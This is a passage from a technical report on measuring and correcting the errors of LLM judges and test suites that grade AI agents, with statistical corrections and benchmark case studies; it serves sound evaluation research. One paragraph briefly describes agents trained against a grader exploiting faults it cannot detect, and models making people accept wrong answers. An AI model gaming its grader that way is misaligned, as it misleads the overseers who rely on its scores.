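Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labels and keeps the one that agrees with the experts most often. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, but by chance some will score higher on these labels and some lower. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% on average, and the developer will believe that the search improved accuracy by seven points, though the difference is due to chance.

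For $k$ prompts with true accuracy $q$, tested on $n$ labels, the expected best score is approximately

$$q + c_k\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 draws) and $\rho$ is the correlation between the prompts' errors. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same attempts, which makes the excess smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the best prompt would score about 85%, and with 0.8 about 83%. Using 400 labels instead of 100 would bring the independent case down to just under 84%. On a separate check set, the chosen prompt would average 80% in every case.

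The error rates can be even more misleading than the accuracy, because each is calculated from only some of the labels. Suppose 20 of the 100 attempts are bad and every prompt has a true false acceptance rate of 20%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the lowest observed rate will be about 5% on average. Choosing the prompt with the best score is still reasonable, since some prompts really are better, but reporting that score as the judge's accuracy is a mistake.

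### When accuracy hides a useless judge

A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the work is good, but its discrimination gap is zero. A judge that accepts 85% of the good work and rejects 85% of the bad work is less accurate but has a gap of 70 points. Cohen's kappa is also zero for the judge that accepts everything, but it doesn't show whether a judge errs more by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work.

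Mohammadi's results include the opposite case, a judge that rejects nearly everything. The test set has 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads the reply | 39% | 33% | 28 points | 63% |
| Same model, checks each step | 14% | 0% | 86 points | 89% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks each step | 1% | 100% | −1 point | 74% |

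The smallest model caught 99% of the faults, more than either of the other judges, because it rejected almost every run, including all the clean ones. Three quarters of the runs were faulty, so it was also more accurate than the reply-only judge. A report that gave only the share of faults caught would have ranked it first, even though it did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

The step-by-step judge wrongly rejected none of the 100 clean runs, but its false rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs the judge rejected would really be faulty.

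### AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench is a collection of labelled web-agent trajectories for testing graders. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories by running agents based on four models on tasks from five benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers judged whether each attempt had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, so a confident explanation could have swayed them as well as the model judges. A second expert labelled one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

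Lù and colleagues compared 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders with these labels. Every model judge was wrong about at least 30% of the work it accepted. The best by this measure, a GPT-4o judge that read a text description of the final page, was wrong about 30.2% of the work it accepted and rejected 16.9% of the good work. The rule-based graders were wrong about only 16.2% of the work they accepted, but they rejected 44.1% of the good work. One failed an agent for answering a question about a national park in a full sentence instead of giving only the name.

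Li reports success rates of 17% to 33% for the four agents, which allow an estimate of the false acceptance rates. For any overall success rate in that range, the GPT-4o judge accepted between 7% and 18% of the bad attempts, and the rules accepted between 2% and 5%. As with the *CXBench* judge, a large share of the accepted attempts were bad despite a fairly low false acceptance rate, because most attempts were bad.

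The WebArena results show how these errors affected the scores:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated all four agents, and the rules underestimated them. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts scored it nine points lower. Each percentage is based on at most 100 attempts, so that gap is uncertain. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks for which Lù and colleagues give this comparison, except that the judge underestimated two agents on WorkArena++.

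The agents and judges in this study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are out of date. Newer models still make many errors as judges. Li tested three of them on patches by 35 coding agents, using the developers' tests as the standard. The median false acceptance rate was about 66% for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Their median false rejection rates ranged from 10% to 22%. The task was demanding because the judges saw only the issue and the patch and couldn't run any code.

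Some of these "wrong" acceptances were probably of correct patches that the tests failed by mistake. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and it disagreed with the test result on 23.4% of them. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four points, although GPT-5.5 may miss the same faults as the judges.

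Newer judges can also underestimate how often agents succeed. On τ-bench's customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol accepted only 21% of the successful attempts and 7% of the failed ones, a discrimination gap of 14 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of 47 points on the same conversations. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each judge and each kind of task. Error rates can also change from one agent to another.

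### Complete recordings, near misses and empty episodes

A grader can look good on a labelled set simply because the cases are easy. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) used cases of different difficulty to test the two graders of MiniWeb, a set of 369 tasks on 65 simulated websites. Programmatic verifiers check the requests that the websites received, and a model judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash reads a rubric, the same requests and the screenshots.

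Pham-Dinh and colleagues started with 183 recordings of people completing the tasks. From each recording they made a near miss, which stops just before the last required step and omits the answer, and an empty episode with no actions.

| Case | Correct verdict | Verifiers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recording | Accept | Accepted all | Accepted 97.8% |
| Near miss | Reject | Accepted 6 of 182 | Accepted 6 of 182 |
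| Empty episode | Reject | Rejected all | Rejected all |

The verifiers' perfect result on the complete recordings is not evidence of their accuracy, because Pham-Dinh and colleagues had kept only recordings that the verifiers accepted. The recordings were also easy for the judge, because its reference answer came from the same recording. Cases like these are informative mainly when the grader fails them. For example, the perfect memo's half marks revealed the missing charts.

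Empty episodes are worth including because some benchmarks reward an agent for doing nothing. But rejecting them shows only that a grader can detect when all the work is missing. Pooling them with harder cases also makes the error rate look lower. Each grader accepted 3.3% of the near misses, but only 1.6% of the near misses and empty episodes combined.

A near miss tests whether the grader detects a missing required step in an otherwise correct attempt, which is closer to the decision it has to make when grading a capable agent. Even these near misses were probably easier to catch than many natural ones, because an agent that skips the last step will often still give an answer and claim to have finished.

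### What the agents' own attempts revealed

Pham-Dinh and colleagues also had a person label 120 attempts by ten agents without seeing either grader's verdict. The sample overrepresented attempts on which the graders disagreed. The last column below gives estimates for all 3,759 attempts, based on the shares found in the labelled sample.

| Graders' verdicts | All attempts | Labelled | Person accepted | Estimated good attempts |
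|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 1,235 |
| Only the judge accepts | 187 | 36 | 34 | 177 |
| Only the verifiers accept | 81 | 24 | 19 | 64 |
| Both reject | 2,256 | 30 | 3 | 226 |

When only the judge accepted an attempt, the person sided with it in 34 of 36 cases. When only the verifiers accepted, the person sided with them in 19 of 24. Most disagreements therefore arose because one grader had wrongly rejected good work. (The published table also credits the judge with 7 of those 24 attempts, which would make 26 in all, so one of the two counts must be wrong. Either way, the results below barely change.)

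Most of the errors, however, were on attempts where the two graders agreed. The person accepted 3 of the 30 attempts that both graders had rejected, and each of those labels represents about 75 attempts. After weighting, the false rejection rate is about 17% for the judge and about 24% for the verifiers. Their false acceptance rates are both below 1%. Auditing only the disagreements and assuming that the graders were right whenever they agreed would have put the judge's accuracy at 98% instead of 92%.

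These estimates are rough. The three accepted attempts in 30 are compatible with a true share of 3% to 26%, which puts the judge's false rejection rate between about 9% and 31%. One of the three could also be the labeller's mistake, because a second person agreed with the first on 93.2% of the attempts that neither was unsure about. The low false acceptance rates are also uncertain, since 30 correct verdicts among the attempts that both graders accepted can't rule out a rate of about 6% for the judge.

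Still, the judge wrongly rejected about 17% of the agents' good attempts, compared with 2.2% of the complete human recordings. Agents may take valid routes that nobody recorded, and a set of human demonstrations doesn't test how a grader handles them.

The audit also found eight tasks with a faulty check or an unnecessary requirement. For example, one check let an agent join a meeting without the passcode. Pham-Dinh and colleagues corrected these and later removed seven tasks, so the error rates are for an earlier version of the benchmark.

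A model's record as a judge in one setting is weak evidence of how it will do in another. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model behind this judge, also accepted about two thirds of failed patches in Li's study. The comparison is loose because the tasks and reference standards differ. But on MiniWeb the model had a rubric for each step and a log of what had happened, and it had neither for the patches.

### Planting defects

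Another way to find defects a grader misses is to introduce one defect into work known to be good and see whether the verdict changes. Software engineers have long tested their test suites this way, a method called mutation testing.

Shi and colleagues tested 603 programmatic verifiers that Scale AI had generated with coding models. Every verifier gave full marks to its reference answer. The researchers then changed the most important number in each of 38 deliverables, an error that would make the document useless to a client. None of the 38 failed. In 25 cases the score didn't change at all. In the other 13, a check caught the wrong number, but the final score averaged so many items that it fell by no more than 10.7%. A model judge that adds up rubric points can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues recommend strict pass-or-fail checks on the core facts, so that a document fails if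 its most important number is wrong.

Each defective version should be compared with the clean version it came from. Mohammadi's reply-only judge rejected between 34% and 76% of the defective versions in the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, although it could not have detected those faults from the reply alone. It rejected the clean versions just as often, because it tended to reject work on some kinds of request whether or not there was a fault. Subtracting the rejection rate on the clean versions gives the correct detection rate of zero.

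Planted defects give exact labels at little cost, and a judge that repeatedly misses one kind of defect probably needs fixing before anyone pays for more expert labels. Planted defects are less useful for estimating how often a judge will miss an agent's natural errors, because an artificial edit can leave clues that a real mistake wouldn't. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still stated the right one, and a judge reading the steps could notice the mismatch. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded.

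The share of planted defects that a judge accepts depends on how common each kind is, which is decided by the person who plants them. Mohammadi used 50 faults of each of six types, and the step-by-step judge accepted 14% of them overall. If half of an agent's real faults were invented promises and the rest were spread evenly over the other five types, the judge would accept about 41%. If the agent never invented promises, it would accept less than 1%. Experts have to label a real agent's own failures to find out which figure is closer for that agent.

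## Correcting a score for grader error

Once a grader's two error rates have been measured on a calibration set, simple arithmetic converts the judged rate into an estimate of the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges, and it works the same way for a test suite.

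### From the judged rate to the true rate

Everything a grader accepts is either good work that it accepts correctly or bad work that it accepts by mistake. With $p$ for the true rate, $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $r$ for the false rejection rate, the judged rate $j$ is therefore

$$j = p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,a$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{j-a}{1-r-a}$$

The numerator subtracts the share of work that the grader would accept even if all of it were bad. The denominator is the discrimination gap.

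Suppose a grader accepts 90 of 100 attempts that experts labelled good and 30 of 100 that they labelled bad. It then accepts 600 of 1,000 attempts that no expert has seen. The corrected estimate of the share that are good is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. This matches the 600 acceptances, because at those rates the grader would accept 450 of 500 good attempts and 150 of 500 bad ones.

The raw score differs from the true rate by

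$$j - p = a - p\,(a+r)$$

so it is too high when the true rate is below $a/(a+r)$ and too low when it is above. For this grader the turning point is 75%. An agent with a true rate of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true rate of 95% would score 87%. The error rates of the rule-based graders in AgentRewardBench put their turning point somewhere between 4% and 10%. They would therefore underestimate almost any agent worth using, as they did all four on WebArena.

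The formula can give a corrected rate below 0% or above 100%. For example, if the grader had accepted only 25% of the attempts, the corrected rate would be −8%. Lee and colleagues replace such results with 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The impossible value is worth reporting too, because it may be due to chance but may also mean that the error rates don't apply to these attempts.

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth, so it carries their mistakes into the corrected rate.

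### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The usual 95% interval around the raw score is 60% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the corrected rate of 50%. Grading more attempts would narrow the interval but would not correct the grader's error.

The corrected rate depends on three estimates. An error of one point in the judged rate moves it by $1/d$ points, where $d$ is the discrimination gap as a fraction. An error of one point in the false acceptance rate moves it by $(1-p)/d$, and one in the false rejection rate by $p/d$. If the three estimates are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

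$$\frac{1}{d^2}\left[\frac{j(1-j)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_B} + \frac{p^2\,r(1-r)}{n_G}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of graded attempts, and $n_B$ and $n_G$ are the numbers of labelled bad and good attempts. In the example, the square root is 5.2 points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus about 10. Just over half of the variance comes from the false acceptance rate, and the rest comes in nearly equal parts from the false rejection rate and the 1,000 verdicts. Even a million verdicts would only reduce the margin to 8.9 points, because the two error rates would still rest on 200 labels.

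Lee and colleagues refine this interval for small samples. They add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each class of labels, so that a grader with no observed errors doesn't count as perfect. They also add about two acceptances and two rejections to the graded attempts, and shift the interval's centre slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval is 39% to 60%.

They tested the interval using the error rates and sample sizes from this example, running 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. At every rate, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the turning point. The simulations assumed constant error rates, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real graders' error rates are constant.

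A small discrimination gap magnifies all three sources of uncertainty. With GPT-6 Sol's gap of 14 points on τ-bench's conversations, an error of one point in the judged rate becomes an error of seven points in the corrected rate. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, the same 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels would give a margin of 37 points either way. The corrected rate would still be right on average, but a single estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use.

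Correcting a grader with more than two verdicts, such as "complete", "partial" and "failed", requires a table of how often it gives each verdict to work that truly belongs in each category. Inverting that table replaces the division by the gap used for two verdicts. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers sorted into six grades by a judge that tended to avoid the extremes. The judge put about 312 papers in a grade that really held 250, and the correction lowered this to about 265. But the estimate's standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 papers, because the error rates for all six grades had to be estimated from 200 labels.

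### Correcting scores before comparing agents

If a grader has the same error rates for two agents, the difference between their judged rates equals the true difference multiplied by the grader's discrimination gap. In the running example, where the gap is 0.6, judged rates of 60% and 54% would mean true rates ten points apart. Such a grader can't change the order of the agents, so a ranking needs no correction.

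A ranking can be wrong when the grader's error rates differ between agents, and estimating the rates separately for each agent may help. Lee and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies. They ranked six older models by how often people preferred them, using 10% of the votes for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method recovered the exact order given by the human votes.

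| Model judge | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking of the agents was already mostly right, and with few labels, noise in the corrections distorted the ranking more than the grader's errors had. Correcting each agent separately therefore makes sense only with enough labels to show that the grader's error rates differ between agents.

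### Dividing the labels between good and bad work

Because the error rates contribute unequally to the uncertainty, an equal number of good and bad attempts isn't always the best calibration set. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for graders with low error rates:

$$\frac{n_B}{n_G} \approx \frac{1-j}{j}\sqrt{\frac{a}{r}}$$

They suggest labelling a small pilot, such as ten attempts of each class, to estimate the two error rates, and then using the formula to divide the remaining labels between good and bad work. The formula assigns more labels to bad work when the judged rate is low or when most of the grader's errors are accepting bad work.

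In the running example, the rule gives 107 bad and 93 good attempts, which hardly narrows the interval. It matters more for a weak agent. With a true rate of 10%, the margin is 14.4 points with 100 labels of each class and 12.1 with the rule's 151 bad and 49 good attempts. Choi and colleagues also give the exact optimum, which sets $n_B/n_G$ equal to $\frac{(1-p)\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{p\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$. For the weak agent, that gives 186 bad and 14 good attempts, with a margin of 11.4 points. The two rules differ because a false acceptance rate of 30% isn't low.

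Neither rule accounts for the labelling needed to find the attempts. An expert has to label an attempt before anyone knows whether it is good, so collecting 49 good attempts from an agent with a true rate of 10% would take about 490 labels. Labelling 200 random attempts would yield about 180 bad and 20 good ones, which is almost the optimal split.

But someone who has 200 random labels for this agent doesn't need the correction. The share that the experts accepted is an estimate of the true rate, with a margin of 4.2 points instead of the corrected score's 11.4. In the running example, too, 200 random labels alone give a smaller margin than the corrected score, 7 points instead of 10. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and doesn't use what a random sample of labels shows about the true rate.

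### Combining random labels with the grader's verdicts

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, that uses both kinds of information. It starts from the judged rate and subtracts the difference between grader and experts on a random sample of labelled attempts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this difference estimator with the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the grader accepts a share $\bar g$ of the labelled attempts and the experts accept $\bar y$, the estimate is

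$$\hat p = j - (\bar g - \bar y)$$

Suppose the 200 labels in the running example come from a random sample of the agent's work. The grader accepts 120 of these attempts and the experts accept 100, so the grader's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 60% − 10 points = 50%. The estimate's margin of error is 6.8 points with 1,000 graded attempts and would be 6.0 points with an unlimited number.

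The tuned form starts from the experts' labels and uses the verdicts to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(j - \bar g)$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of zero, the estimate uses only the labels, and with a weight of one, it is the difference estimator. For a large number of graded attempts, the best weight is the share of accepted attempts that are good minus the share of rejected attempts that are good. In the example, 90 of the 120 accepted attempts (75%) and 10 of the 80 rejected attempts (12.5%) are good, so the best weight is 0.625. With only 1,000 graded attempts, it falls to 0.52 because the judged rate is also uncertain.

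If the grader by chance accepts 64% of the labelled attempts but 60% of the others, the labelled sample probably contains slightly too much good work. If the experts accept 52% of the labelled attempts, the tuned estimate is 52% + 0.52 × (60% − 64%), or 49.9%.

| Method, with 200 labels | Margin with 1,000 graded attempts | With unlimited graded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.3 points | ±8.9 |
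| Labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Difference estimator | ±6.8 | ±6.0 |
| Tuned form | ±5.7 | ±5.5 |

The tuned form beats labels alone because the grader's verdicts remove some of the sampling error, and it beats the correction because the labels measure the true rate directly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' labels, the verdicts reduce the variance of the label-only estimate by a fraction of up to $\rho^2$, which is 37.5% here. With 1,000 graded attempts, the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 291 labels would alone. Grading more attempts could raise that to at most 320.

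Without tuning, using the grader's verdicts can make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, the same grader and unlimited graded attempts, the margin is 4.7 points for the difference estimator, compared with 4.2 for the labels alone and 3.6 for the tuned form. The best weight prevents this loss of precision in large samples, but Choi and colleagues point out that it can still occur in small ones, because the weight itself has to be estimated.

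All these gains depend on the labelled attempts being a random sample of the work in question. A calibration set built from 100 good and 100 bad attempts would start the tuned form from a rate of 50%, which would be wrong unless that was the agent's true rate.

### What "efficient" estimators add

Chen and colleagues prove that when labels and verdicts are both yes or no, no well-behaved method has lower variance in large samples than the tuned form. Two other methods, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator, also reach this minimum variance. Maximum likelihood finds the true rate and error rates that together make the observed counts most probable. The efficient estimator replaces each verdict with the share of good work among labelled attempts with that verdict, then averages over all attempts.

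For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same calculation as weighting the labels back by verdict, described earlier for partial sets of labels. In the running example, the grader accepted 720 of the 1,200 attempts and rejected 480. Taking 75% of the accepted attempts and 12.5% of the rejected ones gives 600 good attempts, or 50%. Someone who has labeled a random sample from each verdict group and weighted the labels correctly therefore doesn't need a further correction. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the weighted error rates would give the same true rate.

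The efficient estimator is more useful for graders that give a score, because the relation between score and quality may not be a straight line. In simulations with a three-point rating, Chen and colleagues got the narrowest intervals by estimating the average true quality separately for each rating or by fitting a flexible curve.

They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with Claude Opus 4 against each of three other models. They labelled a random 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons and used GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. The discrimination gaps were small, between 14 and 46 points. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned and efficient methods, 35 to 44 for the difference estimator, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the 0–100% range a win rate can take.

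Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from the human votes alone in this comparison. A standard 90% interval from 41 to 49 votes would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so using the judges apparently did not reduce the number of labels needed. With such small gaps, even the best judge could in theory have narrowed the interval by only about a tenth, and estimating the extra quantities from fewer than 50 labels could easily cancel that gain.

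### When a model judge saves human labels

Lee and colleagues work out when 100 labels spent on calibrating a judge give a better estimate of an agent's success rate than 100 random labels with no judge. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction and assume unlimited free verdicts from the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, its accuracy must be at least 85.4%, and that minimum is enough only when the agent's true success rate is 50%. A judge with 90% accuracy saves labels for true rates between 17% and 83%, and one with 95% accuracy saves them between 6% and 94%. Very weak and very strong agents need fewer labels to measure directly because their results vary little.

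On Chatbot Arena comparisons with Alpaca-13B, an early open model, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, GPT-4.1 mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. People also disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, so part of each judge's measured error probably comes from unpredictable individual votes, and a better judge couldn't remove that part.

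Choi and colleagues make the same comparison as a ratio. It is the number of random labels needed for a given precision, divided by the number of calibration labels needed:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{\left[p\sqrt{r(1-r)} + (1-p)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed if the ratio is above one. In the running example the ratio is 0.63, so 200 calibration labels are only as informative as about 125 randomly sampled ones.

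Eight models answered MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and each judged the other seven's answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model had a ratio above one. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, none did. A judge's accuracy predicted the ratio poorly. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when judging Llama 3.1 8B, and that pair had the highest ratio, 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, but that pair's ratio was 0.25, so calibrating the judge would take four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly.

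The calculation favours the judge, because it assumes the ideal division between good and bad answers and leaves out the cost of finding them. When Choi and colleagues added the price of running the judge, each of the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. Having an expert read a long trajectory will usually cost more than that, but having a judge read one also costs more than having it check a single letter.

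Neither test contains agent tasks, and neither do the two collections of preferences that Lee and colleagues used. The audit in *CXBench* does concern an agent, and its error rates and true rate give a rough estimate of 0.94 for the ratio. A hundred calibration labels would then be worth 94 random ones, so using the judge would require slightly more labels than random labelling alone.

Whether a model judge saves expert labels depends as much on the method as on the judge. The results above all concern the Rogan–Gladen correction, so they don't show that judges can't reduce expert work. If the *CXBench* labels were a random sample, the tuned form with unlimited graded attempts would make 100 of them as informative as about 194 without the judge.

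### What has to stay the same

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise because it assumes less about where the labels came from. Lee and colleagues compare the methods by what has to match between the labelled attempts and the attempts being scored. They also simulate a mismatch by varying the share of good work in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, with the true rate fixed at 50% and the error rates fixed at those of the running example.

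The last two columns below show each method's estimate at the two extremes if there were no sampling error. The correct estimate is 50% in every row.

| Method | What has to match | Estimate if 25% of the labelled work is good | Estimate if 75% is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | The true rate | 25% | 75% |
| Difference estimator | The judged rate minus the true rate | 40% | 60% |
| Weighting by verdict | The share of good work among accepted attempts, and among rejected ones | 32% | 66% |
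| Rogan–Gladen correction | The two error rates | 50% | 50% |

The tuned form isn't in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but with many graded attempts it gives the same answers as weighting by verdict. (The raw score needs no labels and gives 60% in both cases. It is right only if the judged and true rates happen to be equal.)

Weighting by verdict fails here because the share of accepted attempts that are good depends on the agent's true success rate, as in the first invented example.

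The choice of method depends on how the labels were obtained. If experts can label a random sample of the attempts that need a score, the tuned form or weighting by verdict makes the best use of the labels, and the random sampling provides the required match. If the labels come from an older collection, or from a set deliberately balanced between good and bad work, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the only method in the table that can work, though its interval is wide. Experts can also label a few random attempts from the new work to check whether the corrected score agrees with them.

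The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled and unlabeled sets, which may not hold. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable because the judge and prompt are the same for both, but the same judge may err more often on long answers or on a particular style. They suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long answers and then combining the corrected results. This helps with differences that evaluators have recorded, but a new agent may also change the error rates in ways they haven't recorded.

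### When only bounds on the errors are available

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range for each error rate. Suppose the running example's grader accepts between 20% and 40% of bad work and rejects between 5% and 15% of good work. A judged rate of 60% then implies a true rate between 36% and 62%. The low end corresponds to the most lenient grader (40% and 5%), and the high end to the strictest (20% and 15%). This range reflects only uncertainty about the error rates, and sampling error in the judged rate adds further uncertainty.

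Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood with limits on the grader's two error rates. When there are few labels, the limits keep an unlucky sample from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates. The limits are a 75% interval for each error rate, calculated from the same human labels, so nobody has to know them in advance. In the example, the grader accepts 30 of the 100 bad attempts, so the false acceptance rate would have to stay between about 25% and 36%.

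Setting limits on the grader's error rates reduces the variance of the corrected score but biases it if a true rate lies outside them. If the limits are fixed in advance and wrong, more labels will not remove the bias. Limits estimated from the labels narrow as the sample grows and are less likely to cause lasting bias, although the proofs cover only error rates fixed at a single value. For a strong agent, a wrong assumption about the false rejection rate distorts the corrected score most, because most of the agent's work is good.

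On two collections of text, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without limits, which is like having 10% more labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and applying separate limits to each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, like having 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels. Neither collection involves agents, whose attempts at the same task are often related in ways that this likelihood ignores.

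A decision sometimes requires only evidence that the agent's true success rate is above a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the threshold into a judged rate, the share of attempts the grader accepts, and adds a margin for uncertainty in both the verdicts and the error rates. In the running example, a threshold of 40% converts to a judged rate of 30% + 0.6 × 40%, or 54%. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing an agent exactly at the threshold, the margin is 5.6 points. The grader therefore has to accept at least 59.6% of the 1,000 attempts, and it accepted 60%, so the agent narrowly passes.

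A margin based only on the 1,000 verdicts would have set the passing score at 56.6% and let through too many agents below the threshold. Feng and colleagues accept that their test is less likely than prediction-powered inference to pass a good agent, but they prefer it because it shows how much each of the judge's error rates adds to the difficulty, which helps in choosing a better judge. With 200 random labels and no judge, an agent would pass if the experts accepted at least about 46% of its attempts, so an agent with a true rate of 50% would usually pass.

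## Reusing measured error rates for a new agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction can use error rates from an older collection of labelled attempts, but only if the grader errs as often on the new agent's work as it did on the old agent's. Error rates measured by having experts label one agent's work may therefore not apply to later versions, even if the grader hasn't changed.

### Why an unchanged grader can err differently

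A false acceptance rate is an average over the bad attempts in the calibration set. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of crude failures and 60% of subtle ones. If a fifth of an agent's failures are subtle, the false acceptance rate is 20%. If half of a better agent's failures are subtle, the rate is 35%, even though the grader's acceptance rate for each kind of failure is unchanged.

Model judges can also reject more good work when trajectories are long. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, quote an analysis of three model judges on AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web-agent attempts. The judges rejected 12% to 16% of the good work among the shortest third of trajectories, but 52% to 82% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would lose credit for much of its good work. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis,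 and they warn that it doesn't show length alone causes the rejections. Long attempts may also come from harder tasks.

A grader's error rate also depends on the agent's habits. Li counted how often two agents broke τ-bench's rule against calling a tool and replying in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so an average of 7.4 times in each successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. A judge that enforces this rule will reject far more of Claude's good work than of GPT-4o's. Unfair tests in a test suite can also favour an agent trained on a project's history.

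Training against a similar grader could be worse, because it rewards an agent for anything the grader accepts, including work with faults the grader can't detect. Li cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a fixed reward model's scores kept rising after true quality began to fall. Li also cites a study finding that training on human feedback can make people accept more of a model's wrong answers. Li's own experiments don't measure this effect.

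The two error rates can also change because a new agent succeeds and fails on different tasks. If it solves more problems whose correct solutions are hard to recognise, its false rejection rate will be higher, even if the grader treats all agents' solutions to the same problem alike.

Rerunning the grader on the old labelled attempts reveals none of this, because none of them came from the new agent. It can detect a change in the grader, though.

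### Shrinking a difference and favouring an agent

If a grader has the same error rates for two agents, it shrinks the measured difference between them but keeps their order. If the error rates differ, it can also create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one. Epidemiologists call the first kind of error non-differential and the second differential.

Suppose both agents truly succeed half the time, and the grader has the false acceptance rates from the example of crude and subtle failures:

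| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Good work the grader accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Bad work the grader accepts | 20% | 35% |
| Judged rate | 55% | 62.5% |
| Rate corrected with the old agent's error rates | 50% | 60.7% |

The raw comparison shows a false gain of 7.5 points. Correcting both scores with the old rates makes it 10.7 points.

Write $o$ for the old agent and $n$ for the new one, with $p$, $a$, $r$ and $d$ for the true rate, false acceptance rate, false rejection rate and discrimination gap as before. The amount by which the grader favours the new agent is

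$$\delta = (1-p_n)(a_n-a_o) - p_n(r_n-r_o)$$

and the difference between the judged rates is

$$j_n - j_o = d_o\,(p_n-p_o) + \delta$$

Correcting the new agent's score with the old error rates gives an estimate that is wrong by

$$\frac{\delta}{d_o}$$

The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies the favour, because it divides $\delta$ by the old gap. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 points, and dividing by 0.7 turns it into an error of 10.7 points. If the old gap had been 0.2 instead of 0.7, the error would have been 37.5 points.

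Whether the correction helps depends on how much the agents' true rates differ. The next table uses the same error rates and changes only the new agent's true rate.

| New agent's true rate | True gain | Raw gain | Gain after correction with old rates |
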